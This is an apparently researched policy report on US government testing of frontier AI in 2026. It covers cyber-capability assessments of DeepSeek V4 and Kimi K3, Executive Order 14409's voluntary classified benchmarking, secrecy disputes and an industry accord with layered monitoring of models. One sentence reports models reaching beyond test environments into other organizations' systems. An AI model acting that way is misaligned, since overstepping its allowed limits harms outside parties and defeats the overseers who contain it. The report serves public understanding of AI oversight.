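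DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance. The center compared such scores over time and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own figures had put DeepSeek V4 level with American models only two months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. The model did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported and worse on others, including PortBench, a private benchmark that has models rewrite a program in another language. It scored 44 percent on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. This is a good argument for testing by someone other than the seller, and for the commission's advice to keep test data away from developers.

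A single score also hides differences between fields. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on one set of mathematics problems, 97 percent to 92 percent, but solved an estimated 32 percent of the hacking challenges, compared with 46 percent for Opus 4.6. The formula assumes that one number describes a model's ability in every field. That is acceptable for tracking a trend, but an official worried about cyberattacks should look at the cyber results alone.

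The center also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Seven months earlier, it had reported a cost advantage for an American model. The center published a result that did not suit the administration, which is modest evidence that its staff were reporting what they found.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

The American and British institutes worked together again in July 2026 to assess the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters, after which anyone could run it.

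One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most cyber-capable models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

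The other test, "The Last Ones," simulated a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also noted that the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

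The samples are small, so a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a model that fails all 41 browser attacks could have a true rate of up to 7 percent, if the 41 flaws are a random sample of similar ones. The broad ranking of the models is much more reliable than any single figure, and the institutes rightly called their assessment preliminary.

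### Executive Order 14409

By the time of the Kimi K3 test, the president had given the most sensitive part of the work to others. In May 2026 the center's role had seemed to be growing. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). These let the government assess models before release and after deployment, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reported, and the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the AI Action Plan. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that TRAINS would evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the page about the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

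On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its third section gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things, with NIST only in a consulting role.

The agencies have to create a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. They also have to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models are above it, after consulting other officials.

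The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company with a new model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners." The company and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or permit for new models.

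Suppose a company finishes a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. It asks the NSA to run the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides that the model is covered. Government staff use it for 30 days. Then a few power companies and banks spend some weeks using it to look for holes in their own networks, before everyone else gets it. The test determines who gets early access, but the order sets no score at which the company would have to withhold the model.

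The table compares this with the arrangement of 2024.

| Question | Memorandum of October 2024 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads on contact with developers? | AISI | Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the framework, and NIST is consulted |
| Who tests cyber abilities? | AISI, with classified tests by the NSA | A classified process, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered |
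| Who tests for biological and chemical risks? | AISI, with help from other agencies | Not covered |
| Who tests for nuclear risks? | The Department of Energy | Not covered |
| Does anyone outside government get early access? | Not covered | Trusted partners |

The order covers only cyber abilities, so biological and chemical tests stay with the center and its partners. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles warned that this split could confuse companies about which agency to work with. A developer might have to give the same new model to the NSA for hacking tests and to the center for biology tests, on different terms.

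### The argument over the order

Some critics wanted the government to have more power. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted reporting to be mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run an evaluation program. The Congressional Research Service listed ways a voluntary scheme could fail: a major developer might decline to participate, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

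The White House replied that it had chosen these limits deliberately. In a social media post quoted by Newsday, it said the aim was to secure infrastructure and government networks, and that overseeing all new models would be government overreach. A source told Axios that some officials had pushed for a mandatory version, but David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary form and the 30-day limit (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

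The voluntary approach has practical advantages. Most of the companies known to be at the frontier had already agreed to testing, and a company that cooperates can show testers things that would be hard to specify in a law. The approach is weakest with a company that has something to hide, where testing would be most valuable. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), raised the opposite concern, that companies could come to feel obliged to accept reviews described as voluntary.

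The government has also shown that it can act without the framework. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center called the ban chaotic in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) and argued that weakened agencies and contradictory aims made it hard to trust the administration with AI oversight at all. A company deciding whether to show the NSA a powerful model would have to consider that the government might respond with a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how such actions affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

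Another criticism is that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models are above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centers assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision.

Chance could easily cause a model to be misclassified. Suppose, for example, that the classified benchmark has 40 hacking tasks and a model counts as covered if it solves at least 20. A model that would solve 45 percent of all such tasks should not be covered, but it has nearly a one-in-three chance of reaching 20 by luck. A model that would solve 55 percent has about a one-in-five chance of falling short. If an outside laboratory added 40 tasks and the threshold rose to 40 out of 80, the weaker model's chance of being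 misclassified would fall to about one in five. The laboratory might also find faults in the original tasks, which these calculations could not detect.

Adding another assessor takes time, and the window is only 30 days. The federation answered that the research centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none. Early access to a powerful cyber tool is valuable, and without public criteria, a bank that was turned down could not tell whether it had weak security or lacked the right connections.

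### Testing behind closed doors

The public learned less about the tests as they became more important. The center's public reports stopped in June, and the pause was to last while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. There was at least one exception, because the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared six weeks later, perhaps because the model was Chinese or because Britain was involved. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

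Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected within weeks. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models as a service to the country. A detailed list of what a model can break into could help attackers, but a report that DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack mainly helps people who are thinking of using them.

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By early September, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month,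 but the administration later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Test questions have to stay secret, but the government could publish the framework's basic terms, including how long reviews take, how many models it has reviewed and how a company becomes a trusted partner, without revealing anything about how to attack a network.

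Companies made further promises in September, after several had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments into other organizations' systems. On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed an accord on what the president now calls "super intelligence." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

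The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Its layers of oversight resemble those used in banking, and they would be a real safeguard if the outside evaluator had good access and the board acted on what it learned. But the government has no stated role in choosing the evaluator or seeing the report, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the promises, according to ABC News.

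On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The center took its current name soon afterward. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). How the force will divide its work with the center and the NSA is unclear.

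The center still appears to have no law establishing it. It works through NIST's general powers and agreements with partners, such as one for research with the nonprofit OpenMined. A House committee's bill to establish it had not become law when ABC News reported on the center in November. Without such a law, the administration can easily redirect it. Within 16 months of the AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to publish evaluations, stopped most of them, moved part of its work to the NSA and changed its name.

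### The commission's design and the arrangement of late 2026

Several features of this system resemble the commission's ideas. Specialists from many agencies share the testing, and private benchmarks keep developers from training on the questions. NIST has gathered what practitioners know about monitoring AI after deployment, the subject of much of the commission's advice on continuous testing. The commission also expected national laboratories and similar centers to help, as they do in TRAINS.

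The independent centers that would have protected the public from the government's own mistakes are the least realized part of the commission's design. TRAINS, the evaluations of Chinese models and Executive Order 14409 are all meant to find dangers in the models themselves, so none of them would identify a face recognition system that leads to wrongful arrests.

The government now gets early access to AI products it may never buy and uses that access to give defenders a head start, which the commission did not plan for. The commission also gave intelligence agencies no role in judging commercial products. It wanted them to be careful users of AI, but the NSA now examines those products too.

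Elsewhere, the government still addresses the testing of AI it buys and uses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security that requires adopted systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service. These requirements are close to the commission's idea of justified confidence, though tests are needed to show that a system meets them. The center comes closest to what the commission asked for in its agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Under the agreement, which NIST has announced, the center is to support the evaluation of AI when agencies procure it.

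The organizations the new order is meant to protect will need both kinds of testing. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital with one computer technician would know from the NSA's decision that such a model is very good at finding weaknesses, but not how many of its warnings are false, whether the technician can keep up with them, or whether the model might take down a patient records system while looking for flaws.
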